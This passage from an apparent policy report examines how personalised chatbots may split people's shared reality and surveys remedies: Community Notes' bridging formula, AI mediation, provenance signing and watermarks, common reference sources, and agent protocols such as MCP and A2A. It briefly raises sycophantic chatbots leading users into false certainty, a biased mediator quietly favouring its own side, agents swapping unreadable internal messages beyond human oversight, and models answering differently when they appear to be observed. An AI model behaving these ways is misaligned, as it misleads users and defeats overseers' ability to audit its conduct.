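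In the most hopeful trajectory, *cosmopoiesis* or world-making, some of the new frameworks grow large enough for laws, the economy and other institutions to reorganise around them. People would then share criteria for questions such as what counts as evidence or as an agent, or at least have an agreed way to map their disagreements.

Pollak and colleagues offer these as possibilities, without probabilities or dates. They cite online communities as some evidence of paracosm proliferation, but acknowledge that nobody knows how far those communities reflect life offline. The trajectories could coexist. A member of a spiritual community built around chatbots may still accept the election count and take a doctor's advice.

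The list omits the possibility that people's beliefs could grow more alike without any reorganisation of institutions. This could happen if most people come to rely on a few similar models, as the optimists about convergence expect. Reorganisation is also not necessarily good, because institutions could settle on criteria that are mistaken or that suit whoever had the most influence over the models.

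### Philosophical corrigibility

Pollak and colleagues recommend a habit of mind they call *philosophical corrigibility* to avoid atomisation. They borrow the word from AI safety, where a corrigible system tolerates or helps with its operators' attempts to correct it. In people, they define it as clarity about the conditions under which one's beliefs would be open to revision. It lies between refusing to reconsider anything and concluding that no standard is better than another. A corrigible person holds beliefs firmly enough to act on them, tolerates uncertainty, and can recognise when a disagreement comes from two reasonable views rather than from ignorance.

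Pollak and colleagues don't think that teaching people how AI works would be enough. People respond socially to computers even when they know what they are dealing with, and research the paper cites found that messages were no less persuasive when readers knew an AI had written them. In another study, telling children that a robot lacked human abilities reduced their trust in it on some measures, but not how close they felt to it. So they want philosophy to become a civic skill that everyone practises rather than leaves to experts.

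The evidence for this remedy is indirect. School philosophy programmes have improved critical thinking and attainment. "Prebunking", which warns people about misleading techniques before they encounter them, has made people less susceptible to falsehoods online. Neither finding shows that people with different chatbots would stay closer in their beliefs. People who spread falsehoods can also use prebunking. Owen's forum did something similar, and its warning about the company's notice made him harder to correct.

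Openness to revising beliefs can also be a weakness in some conversations. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot led many users to false certainty even though they updated perfectly on what they heard. A person who is ready to change their mind needs some source outside the chat. No one can examine every belief for themselves, so most people will keep relying on experts, and knowing when to trust one may matter more than skill in philosophy. Under the proposal, the work also falls on citizens, and the companies that build chatbots would have to do little. According to the paper's disclosures, Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Google's parent company, and Pollak and Morrin have received grant funding from OpenAI.

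Another difficulty is that people who are each corrigible may still fail to reach a shared reality, because different evidence would change their minds. Suppose Marta would change her mind about the pipe if an engineer dug it up and found the mark of a digger, and Owen would change his only if the contractor's internal emails cleared the contractor. Both are corrigible by the definition, but no single discovery is sure to change the mind of whichever one is wrong. It would help if they compared these conditions before anyone started digging and agreed on one test that both would accept. They could do this without agreeing on anything else.

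## Keeping people on common evidence

Even if Marta and Owen agree on a test that would settle what broke the pipe, both still have to see the result and have reason to believe it. Platforms, researchers and governments have tried several ways to give people who distrust each other evidence they can all use. The best studied is Community Notes, a system on X where volunteers write short corrections that appear under misleading posts.

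### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a majority vote decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses *bridging-based ranking*, which favours things that people who usually disagree both approve of. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts how a volunteer will rate a note:

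predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the prediction when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the software learns these viewpoints from the votes alone, by finding the values that best account for how the votes differ.

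The software looks for values that make its predictions match the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so if either could explain a note's popularity, the software attributes most of it to viewpoint. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ reaches 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters 1, and all of them would give a typical note 0.3. With plenty of ratings, three notes would score roughly as follows.

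| Who rated the note | Helpful ratings | *i*ₙ | Note's viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all helpful | 100% | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| 80% from the left, all helpful; 20% from the right, all unhelpful | 80% | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| Only the left, all helpful | 100% | 0.12 | −0.58 | No |

The second note's values reproduce the votes exactly, giving 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. More votes from the left would not raise its *i*ₙ. The votes on the third note are not enough to tell whether it is good or just left-leaning, and the penalty assigns five-sixths of its popularity to viewpoint. A note therefore needs support from both camps, even if it is very popular in one.

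### Effects on spread, and the cost of delay

When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts than users who saw no notes. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, notes also made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But respondents' ratings of whether the post was "accurate" hardly changed. The researchers speculate that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

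Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect on whole posts. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 and compared each one that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they were attached, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

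| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from other posts in ways that also affect sharing, but the pattern is steep. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

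Part of the delay comes from the formula. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on *i*ₙ works like nine extra ratings that add nothing to the note's score. The first note in the example would therefore need 12 real ratings to reach 0.40. If its ratings averaged 0.5 above the typical note instead of 0.7, it would need 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that failed only on *i*ₙ, and found that a third would qualify if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. Many never get those ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from established contributors after their first day.

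Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on every measure, than those of at least five notes X has already published, with some safety margins. Added to X's own choices, this rule would have published 39% more notes. It would also make the system easier to abuse in one respect, because five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% now.

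X's formula also places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X does this to avoid reading too much into limited data, and that X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the system can miss a division that matters. Suppose a country divides by language and by religion, and the software learns only the language divide. A note would then count as bridging if the religious majority in both language groups liked it, even if the religious minority knew it was false.

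The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* raises this danger. The Board reviews content decisions by Meta, which replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system in 2025. The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or with a record of large disinformation networks, and it doubts that notes can do much about harmful falsehoods where reliable media are lacking. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta accepts the advice in part and promises to update the Board on its criteria for choosing countries.

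### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have also proposed Community Notes on X. People still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months, in which X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. Among notes that got a verdict, both kinds typically waited about six hours for it, so AI had sped up the writing more than the rating.

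AI notes also seem to appeal across political lines, though unevenly. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

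A few AI systems were soon writing more than half of the notes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June a single AI writer run by their team produced 52% of published notes. They also report that AI writers have helped to raise the daily number of published notes by 86%. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed one.

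This gives people more common evidence, but it gives one company control of the platform, its largest note writer and Grok, a chatbot from the same family of models as that writer. The AI writer also learns from what raters liked before, so it could learn to avoid true corrections that one camp would resent, although the bridging rule would block those anyway. Anyone can download the ratings and rerun the published formula, which is a better safeguard than most AI systems offer. But people on Owen's forum could still tell him that a billionaire's bots wrote the notes.

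### The Habermas Machine

Neighbours deciding what to do together need more help than a note correcting a post can give. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for this purpose. They call it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how free discussion can lead to agreement. In experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, groups of usually five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

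1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count picks the best.
4. Participants see a few of the drafts, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the participants rank the new versions.

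Each question takes about 15 minutes. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers gave one member of each of 75 groups some training in mediation and paid them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, but no fairer as summaries of what people had said.

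The groups also became less divided after working with the Habermas Machine, but not after simply exchanging opinions. The researchers measured this by the difference between the percentages of a group that agreed and disagreed with a proposal, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, private conversations with chatbots left the gap between American parties as wide as before. The Habermas Machine may do better because its statements are built from what the other participants think, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

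*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and that the revised statements gave them more than proportional weight.

The machine works from what participants write, so a group in which everyone believes the digger story may end up with a well-phrased statement blaming the contractor. People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on the evidence, as when two people endorse "the company should pay for the fence" for incompatible reasons.

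*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that tried a related method in a harder setting, with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It ranked statements by how much agreement they drew from groups likely to disagree. The participants were already working for peace, so the results may not apply to the wider populations. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back, and it explores AI representatives that deliberate in their place. This would save time, but people might end up with an agreement without having heard the arguments, as Marta and Owen did with the fence.

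### Who chooses the mediator

Some critics think consensus is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, targets and counting rules contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

These assumptions matter most when one side supplies the mediator. Suppose a mediator for the fence dispute writes 32 drafts, and Marta and Owen would both accept ten of them. Owen pays 40% of the cost under one of those ten and 60% under another. A mediator from Owen's provider could always offer the 40% draft. Every sentence in it would be fair, both neighbours would sign, and Marta would never learn that she could have had a better deal.

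Tessler and colleagues' design offers a partial defence, because outsiders can inspect the rule for counting the rankings. They cannot so easily check the model that predicts the rankings or the one that writes the drafts. If only one side trusts the mediator, the two sides will end up arguing about its statement as well. They could reduce the problem by choosing the mediator together, or by having each side's system propose drafts and ranking all the drafts themselves.

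### What signatures and watermarks prove

If someone had filmed the pipe bursting, the neighbours would want to know whether the video was real. One approach is to attach a signed record to the file. The main standard for this, C2PA, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program records how it made the file, calculates a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the video, its fingerprint will differ from the signed one.

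A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. In one method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green words. Ordinary writing would contain about 100 green words in every 200, and the odds of getting 140 or more by chance are less than one in ten million. But in a 20-word text, the same proportion or higher, meaning at least 14 green words, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Short texts therefore carry too weak a signal, and rewriting can remove it from longer ones.

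Both methods give evidence of where content came from but not directly of whether it is true, since a signed photograph can show a staged scene and a watermarked paragraph can be accurate. Signing can also fail. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. The absence of a record proves very little, because screenshots don't preserve the record and many platforms remove it. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave users any sign of where it came from.

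Governments have started to require labels on AI-generated content. China has required both visible and embedded labels since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to show users provenance data from 2027. These rules will affect big companies sooner than they affect someone running an open model at home, who can turn the watermark off.

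Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, surveyed 21 researchers, policymakers and other experts, who preferred provenance standards and regulation to software that tries to spot fakes. They rated detection tools an average of 3.4 out of 7 for effectiveness. The sample is small and mostly European, and the survey records what experts expect, since provenance is not yet common enough for anyone to measure its effect on a whole society.

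### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Good fakes also help people deny real events, an effect the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*. Suppose a genuine video shows the contractor's digger hitting the pipe, and a viewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the digger did it. If such a video is 100 times as likely to exist if the digger hit the pipe than if it didn't, the viewer should become 99% confident. If anyone can make a convincing fake in a minute, the video might be only three times as likely, and the viewer should become only 75% confident, which benefits the contractor even though nobody faked anything.

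The effect may depend on the medium. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2025. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now.

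A signed record could restore much of a picture's lost value as evidence, at least for viewers who trust the signer. But as more cameras sign their pictures, unsigned ones look more suspicious, even if they came from an old phone or from a witness who removed the record for safety.

### Public reference points

All these remedies draw on sources that others maintain, so the notes will get worse if those sources do. R Street found that AI note writers mostly cited news agencies, broadcasters and fact-checkers such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes. In notes that disputed a factual claim, AI and human writers cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times.

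News organisations and Wikipedia need readers, but people who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit them. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, partly because of AI answers. Fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers to write and check articles. Editors also have to remove bad chatbot-written text, and in 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles that were obviously written by AI and that nobody reviewed.

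Official statistics are useful because everyone gets the same number with the same published definition, but people have to believe that the government doesn't interfere with the figures. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. The agency could lose its role as a shared source of evidence even if it kept publishing the same tables.

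Chatbots could support reference points if they gave every user the same sources on matters of public fact. This would take a deliberate choice, because in Hagar's experiment one remembered sentence about a user was enough to change which publishers a model cited. A company could keep memories out of the step that selects sources and still use them to adjust tone or level of detail. In the model of Marta's street, the lasting gap would fall from 51 points to about 25 if half the input to each side's private source came from a common list.

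The list would be more useful if each answer also included a note that every user saw the same list, because Marta would then know what Owen had been shown. Marchal and colleagues also want AI agents to work with provenance systems, so that people can trace claims to their origin. A mistake on the list would reach everyone, so readers would need a public way to challenge an entry, like the one Wikipedia has.

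Supplying common sources is also not enough by itself. When Stray and colleagues added credible news to people's feeds for six months, it did not improve their knowledge of the news.

### Which gaps each remedy can close

| Remedy | Evidence | Beliefs | Conventions | Standards of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Yes, on posts that get a note in time | Somewhat, on the claim in question | No | Perhaps, by showing which sources both camps accept |
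| AI mediation | Only what participants bring | Yes, in small groups | Yes, if they discuss what a term means | Untested |
| Signed records and watermarks | Yes, about where content came from | Only indirectly | No | Only among people who trust the signer |
| Common reference sources | Yes, for people who use them | Only if people trust them | Yes, through published definitions | Little by themselves |

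The evidence column is the strongest, which helps people in bubbles. It helps Owen less, because he has seen the company's notice and gives it no weight. Private dialogues like those of Costello and colleagues might change his mind about one theory, but Marta would not know that his mind had changed.

Community Notes is the most promising place to look for standards of proof because its public data contain millions of judgments by people who usually disagree. Researchers could use the data to find out which kinds of source both sides accept on a given subject. For the pipe, both sides might accept an independent engineer's photographs but not a company statement or a forum post. The neighbours could then commission those photographs, taken with a camera that digitally signs them, and post them where the whole street can see them.

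## Keeping AI systems compatible with each other and readable to people

The misunderstanding over the fence arose between two assistants, so photographs posted in the street would not have prevented it, though they may settle what broke the pipe. Agents from different companies need at least a common format for their messages. Developers have made good progress on that, but much less on making sure that both agents understand a message the same way.

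### What agent protocols standardise

An *agent protocol* is a set of rules for how agents exchange messages with tools or with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Whoever offers a tool publishes a description of it and the exact format of the inputs it accepts, so any agent that follows the protocol can use it without custom code. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the four things it defines:

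- an *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it;
- a *task*, a piece of work with an identifier and a current state, such as "working", "input required" or "completed";
- a *message*, which can contain text, structured data, a link or raw bytes;
- an *artifact*, which is whatever the task produces.

Each agent sees the other's card, messages and results, but not its model, memory or plans. A company can sign its agent's card. A valid signature shows who issued the card, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* warns against treating a card as proof that an agent has permission to do anything.

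### A valid exchange that goes wrong

Suppose Marta's insurer offers to pay for the fence, and its agent uses A2A to get a quote from a fencing firm's agent.

1. The insurer's agent reads the fencing firm's card, checks the signature and finds the skill "fence replacement".
2. It sends the message "Replace the fence between numbers 12 and 14", with structured data giving the length and height.
3. The fencing firm's agent opens a task and marks it as working.
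4. It returns a quote for £900 and marks the task as completed.
5. The insurer's agent accepts the quote.

The fencing firm uses "replace" to mean new panels on the existing posts, while the insurer means new panels and new posts. The flood broke most of the posts, so the £900 will not buy a fence that stands up, even though every message was valid. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one agent asks another to book a flight to New York, but nothing in the protocol ensures that they agree on what a booking involves or what "New York" refers to.

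A mismatch in format is much easier to catch than a mismatch in meaning. If the insurer's agent used version 0.3 of A2A and the fencing firm's agent accepted only version 1.0, the insurer's agent would get an error message at once. It would get no such message if the two agents defined "replace" differently.

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the specifications of 18 agent protocols. They judged that 12 fully define a message format, but that only three, including A2A but not MCP, explicitly support asking for clarification. Under A2A, an agent can mark a task as "input required" and ask a question. The task then waits for an answer, which may take hours if it has to come from a person. But this helps only if the agent recognises that it should ask, and the fencing firm's agent has no reason to question its interpretation of "replace".

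### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of messages between software agents long before language models. KQML, from a US military research programme, labelled every message with its purpose, such as "tell". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, defined 22 types of message in terms of what agents believe and intend. An agent could inform another of something only if it believed the information was true and didn't think the other already knew it. Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent from closing a deal with "so the price is £900", because both sides would already know the price.

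In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh makes the more basic objection that such definitions don't suit agents that different companies build and run, because there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) restates the point, arguing that a standard isn't really a standard if nobody can test whether an agent complies with it.

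The early languages had practical problems too. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) lists FIPA's complicated system of shared concepts among the reasons its language stayed mostly within academic and defence projects. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, add that the standard message types rarely fitted an application closely enough, so developers gave them extra, undocumented meanings.

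Today's protocols are simpler because their designers left the models to work out what messages mean. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot verify this kind of meaning either. A language model can interpret far more phrases than a 1990s program could, but it is just as hard to check in advance how the model will interpret "replace".

### Shared vocabularies

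Companies could agree on definitions of the most important terms. The fencing trade might publish one code for new panels and another for new panels and posts, and every quote would have to use one of them. The companies could still build their agents differently. *CBCL* (2026) cites Gruber's work showing that agents need to agree only on the definitions of the concepts they share, not on how to store knowledge.

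MCP already has a very small vocabulary of this kind. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a request is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A blog post reviewing the first year (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that many tools still have no labels and that the last label is ambiguous, because "outside" can mean beyond a company's network or beyond a single computer.

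A label can also be false. A tool marked as read-only might delete files, so agents have to treat labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted source. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how software could use an untrusted label. The designers decided to call the labels "hints" and leave protection to other safeguards.

Users disagree about whether to expand the vocabulary of labels. Large organisations want more labels so that they can set detailed rules, but developers of autonomous agents dislike anything that makes an agent stop for confirmation. The closest thing in use to filtering tools by label is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

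A fixed vocabulary also makes agents less flexible, since people have to agree on each new term before agents can rely on it. Companies can add private labels to MCP tools in the meantime, but other companies' software will ignore them. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A's similar system of extensions, which companies could use to declare which definitions their agents follow. If an insurer's agent and a fencing firm's agent declared different definitions, they would then get a warning before they agreed on a price.

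### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that share definitions may still apply them differently. Testers could check for this by giving pairs of agents from different companies a job, then seeing whether both have the same understanding afterwards. In the fence case, they would ask each agent separately what work the £900 covers.

Hanabi agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners, which shows why such tests matter. Marchal and colleagues want developers to evaluate how well an AI agent judges the knowledge and trustworthiness of other agents, and whether it can check information that has passed through several of them. They note that existing evaluations mostly check whether an answer matches its sources and cites them correctly.

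The main difficulty in testing agents together is the number of pairs. If 22 companies each had one agent, there would be 231 pairs, and testing each pair on 100 jobs would take 23,100 runs. Whenever one company updated its agent, testers would have to repeat 2,100 of those runs. Rare misunderstandings take even more testing to find. If a pair misunderstands one job in 100, a test of 100 jobs has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 300 jobs to reduce that chance to 5%. Testers would probably have to concentrate on the busiest pairs and the most expensive kinds of mistake.

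### Messages that people can read

If the agents write to each other in ordinary language, Marta or an arbitrator can at least look back and see where the misunderstanding arose. A2A allows this but does not require it. Because a message can consist of raw bytes, two agents could use the protocol to exchange internal representations that no person can read. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario about risks to an electricity grid in which agents develop their own way of communicating.

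Readable messages make agents slower and sometimes less accurate. Putting an internal state into words loses information, and *CBCL* cites research showing that the loss builds up over a long conversation. In the Cache-to-Cache experiment, models that exchanged internal records instead of text were about twice as fast. A slight delay matters little when an agent is getting a quote for a fence, but companies whose agents make thousands of decisions an hour would have a reason to give up readable text.

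People also have limited time to read. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI would take one person more than 190 hours, at ten seconds each. In practice, people would have to read a sample or ask another model to pick out the important parts, and that model could miss something.

Readable text may still mislead. "Replace the fence" is clear English, and a person skimming the exchange would probably notice nothing wrong. Marchal and colleagues want agents to provide an audit trail that sets out their evidence, their tools and the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. They acknowledge that when today's models write out their reasoning, it can be plausible without reflecting how they reached the answer. Plain language is therefore most useful once somebody suspects a mistake and knows where to look.

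### Public records of commitments

Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between agents. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the idea with football. When a referee says "foul", that makes it a foul and changes the state of the game, but a player saying the same word does not. The effect of a message depends on the speaker's role and the rules everyone follows, not on what the speaker privately believes.

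Under this approach, the fencing firm's quote would create a recorded commitment to fit ten metres of new panels on the existing posts for £900 if the insurer accepts by Friday. Anyone with access to the record could check whether the firm kept its word. The insurer's agent could also notice the words "existing posts" before accepting.

Commitments are more flexible than a fixed script because agents can take steps in a different order as long as they keep their promises. *The Civilization Framework* lists several recent systems that add commitments to messages between language-model agents, including one that issues a certificate for each commitment. It also points out that even in the leading system, the commitments are between agents. Marta would need to know which company has to pay if an agent breaks one.

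Recording commitments takes extra work before each deal, and a public record could reveal a firm's prices to its competitors. The parties could protect the prices by keeping the record private and showing it to an arbitrator only if they disagree. But vague wording could still cause misunderstandings. If the record said only that the firm would "replace the fence", both sides could sign it while expecting different fences.

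### What developers have agreed on

The Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025, oversees MCP and A2A. It reported 305 member organisations in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba as handing over agent software to neutral governance to avoid fragmentation. However, members do not necessarily use the same protocols. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

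This cooperation helps agents connect, but it doesn't keep different companies' models consistent in what they tell people. Törnberg and colleagues suggest several ways to do that, including shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits.

A reference dataset would let every company test its models on the same questions. OpinionQA, which Törnberg and colleagues used, could serve as a starting point. It contains 1,540 questions from Pew surveys and records how Democrats and Republicans answered them. If each company ran every new model on these questions and published the results, outsiders could see whether the models' answers were diverging. However, OpinionQA covers only American opinion and would not show whether a model gets its facts right, so it would need a companion set of factual questions with agreed sources.

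An independent audit could check what AI assistants tell different users. Hagar's test of remembered details shows that such an audit is feasible, though he ran it on purpose-built software. To audit a commercial assistant, researchers could set up accounts with different histories, ask each the same questions, and compare the facts and sources separately from the tone. They would need about 400 answers per profile to reliably detect that an assistant cites a publisher in 60% of answers to one profile and 50% of answers to another. With 20 questions, five profiles and six assistants, the audit would need 240,000 answers. The accounts would also have to look realistic, because models may answer differently if the user appears to be a researcher.

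Törnberg and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to cooperate because they want to protect their data, stand out from competitors and please their existing users. Pooled feedback, which nearly eliminated the differences between two copies of a small model, would conflict with all three aims. Companies should find audits easier to accept because audits examine only a system's answers, although a company that advertises personalisation may not want the public to see how much those answers vary. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that governments could set common standards without forcing companies to hand over raw user data.

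### Whose preferences a common baseline should reflect

If companies pool their feedback, they have to decide how much each person's preferences count. Suppose one company has 80 million users, 70% of whom prefer answer X to answer Y on a political question. Another has 20 million users, 30% of whom prefer X. In the country as a whole, including people who use neither product, 45% prefer X.

| How the companies weight the feedback | Share preferring X |
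|---|---|
| Every user counts equally | 62% |
| Each company counts equally | 50% |
| The feedback matches the country's population | 45% |

If the companies train their models to give the more popular answer, the first rule leads to X and the third to Y. Either way, both models would always give an answer that a large minority rejects. Törnberg and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't leave such choices to market share or engineering convenience. They want the public to have a say in who is represented, how to combine conflicting preferences, and when to protect a minority view from the majority.

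Marchal and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding what AI agents should treat as common knowledge. A shared body of well-supported facts would help a society function, but standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures, and central moderation could exclude some people's knowledge. They suggest agreeing at least on procedures that keep the system transparent, open to revision and outside any one organisation's control.

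The case for a common baseline is much stronger for questions of fact than for questions that depend partly on values. Every assistant should give the same account of what the water company's notice said, because that does not depend on anybody's preferences. On questions such as whether the company should be publicly owned, developers could agree that models should describe the main positions fairly, without training them all to favour the most popular one.

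### One standard or several with translation

A common standard can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Marchal and colleagues warn of "monocultures" in which most AI agents frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. Suppose there is a 2% chance that whoever defines a term gets it wrong. If 20 companies share one definition, there is the same 2% chance that all of them are wrong, and comparing their agents would not reveal the error. If each company writes its own definition and their mistakes are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong, but almost no chance that all of them are. An error would also be easier to spot, because the wrong definition would differ from the others.

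This calculation overstates how much protection separate definitions would provide, because it assumes that models make mistakes independently, and models from different companies already share many mistakes. Separate definitions would also cause more everyday misunderstandings unless the agents could translate between them.

Translation has its own problems. Translating directly between twenty vocabularies would take 190 translators, one for each pair. With a common intermediate vocabulary, each company would need only one translator, but an error in that vocabulary could again affect everyone. Errors also add up when a message passes through several translators. If each is right 99% of the time, a term that passes through five of them will be correct about 95% of the time. Yuan and colleagues recommend that translators use published, versioned rules and record which rule they applied. When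 a term has no exact equivalent, the translator should ask for clarification or refer the matter to a person.

The best arrangement is probably for agents to share a small set of standards for things like identity, dates, units and money, where variety has little value, and for companies to keep their own vocabularies for most other things. Before an agent accepted a deal, it would restate the terms in its own words and wait for the other side to confirm them. The insurer's agent would write "new panels and new posts for £900", and the fencing firm's agent could object. This takes one extra exchange, and neither company has to change its definition of "replace". The check could still fail if both agents missed the difference, so for an expensive job they could also send the restatement to Marta, who knows that the posts are broken.
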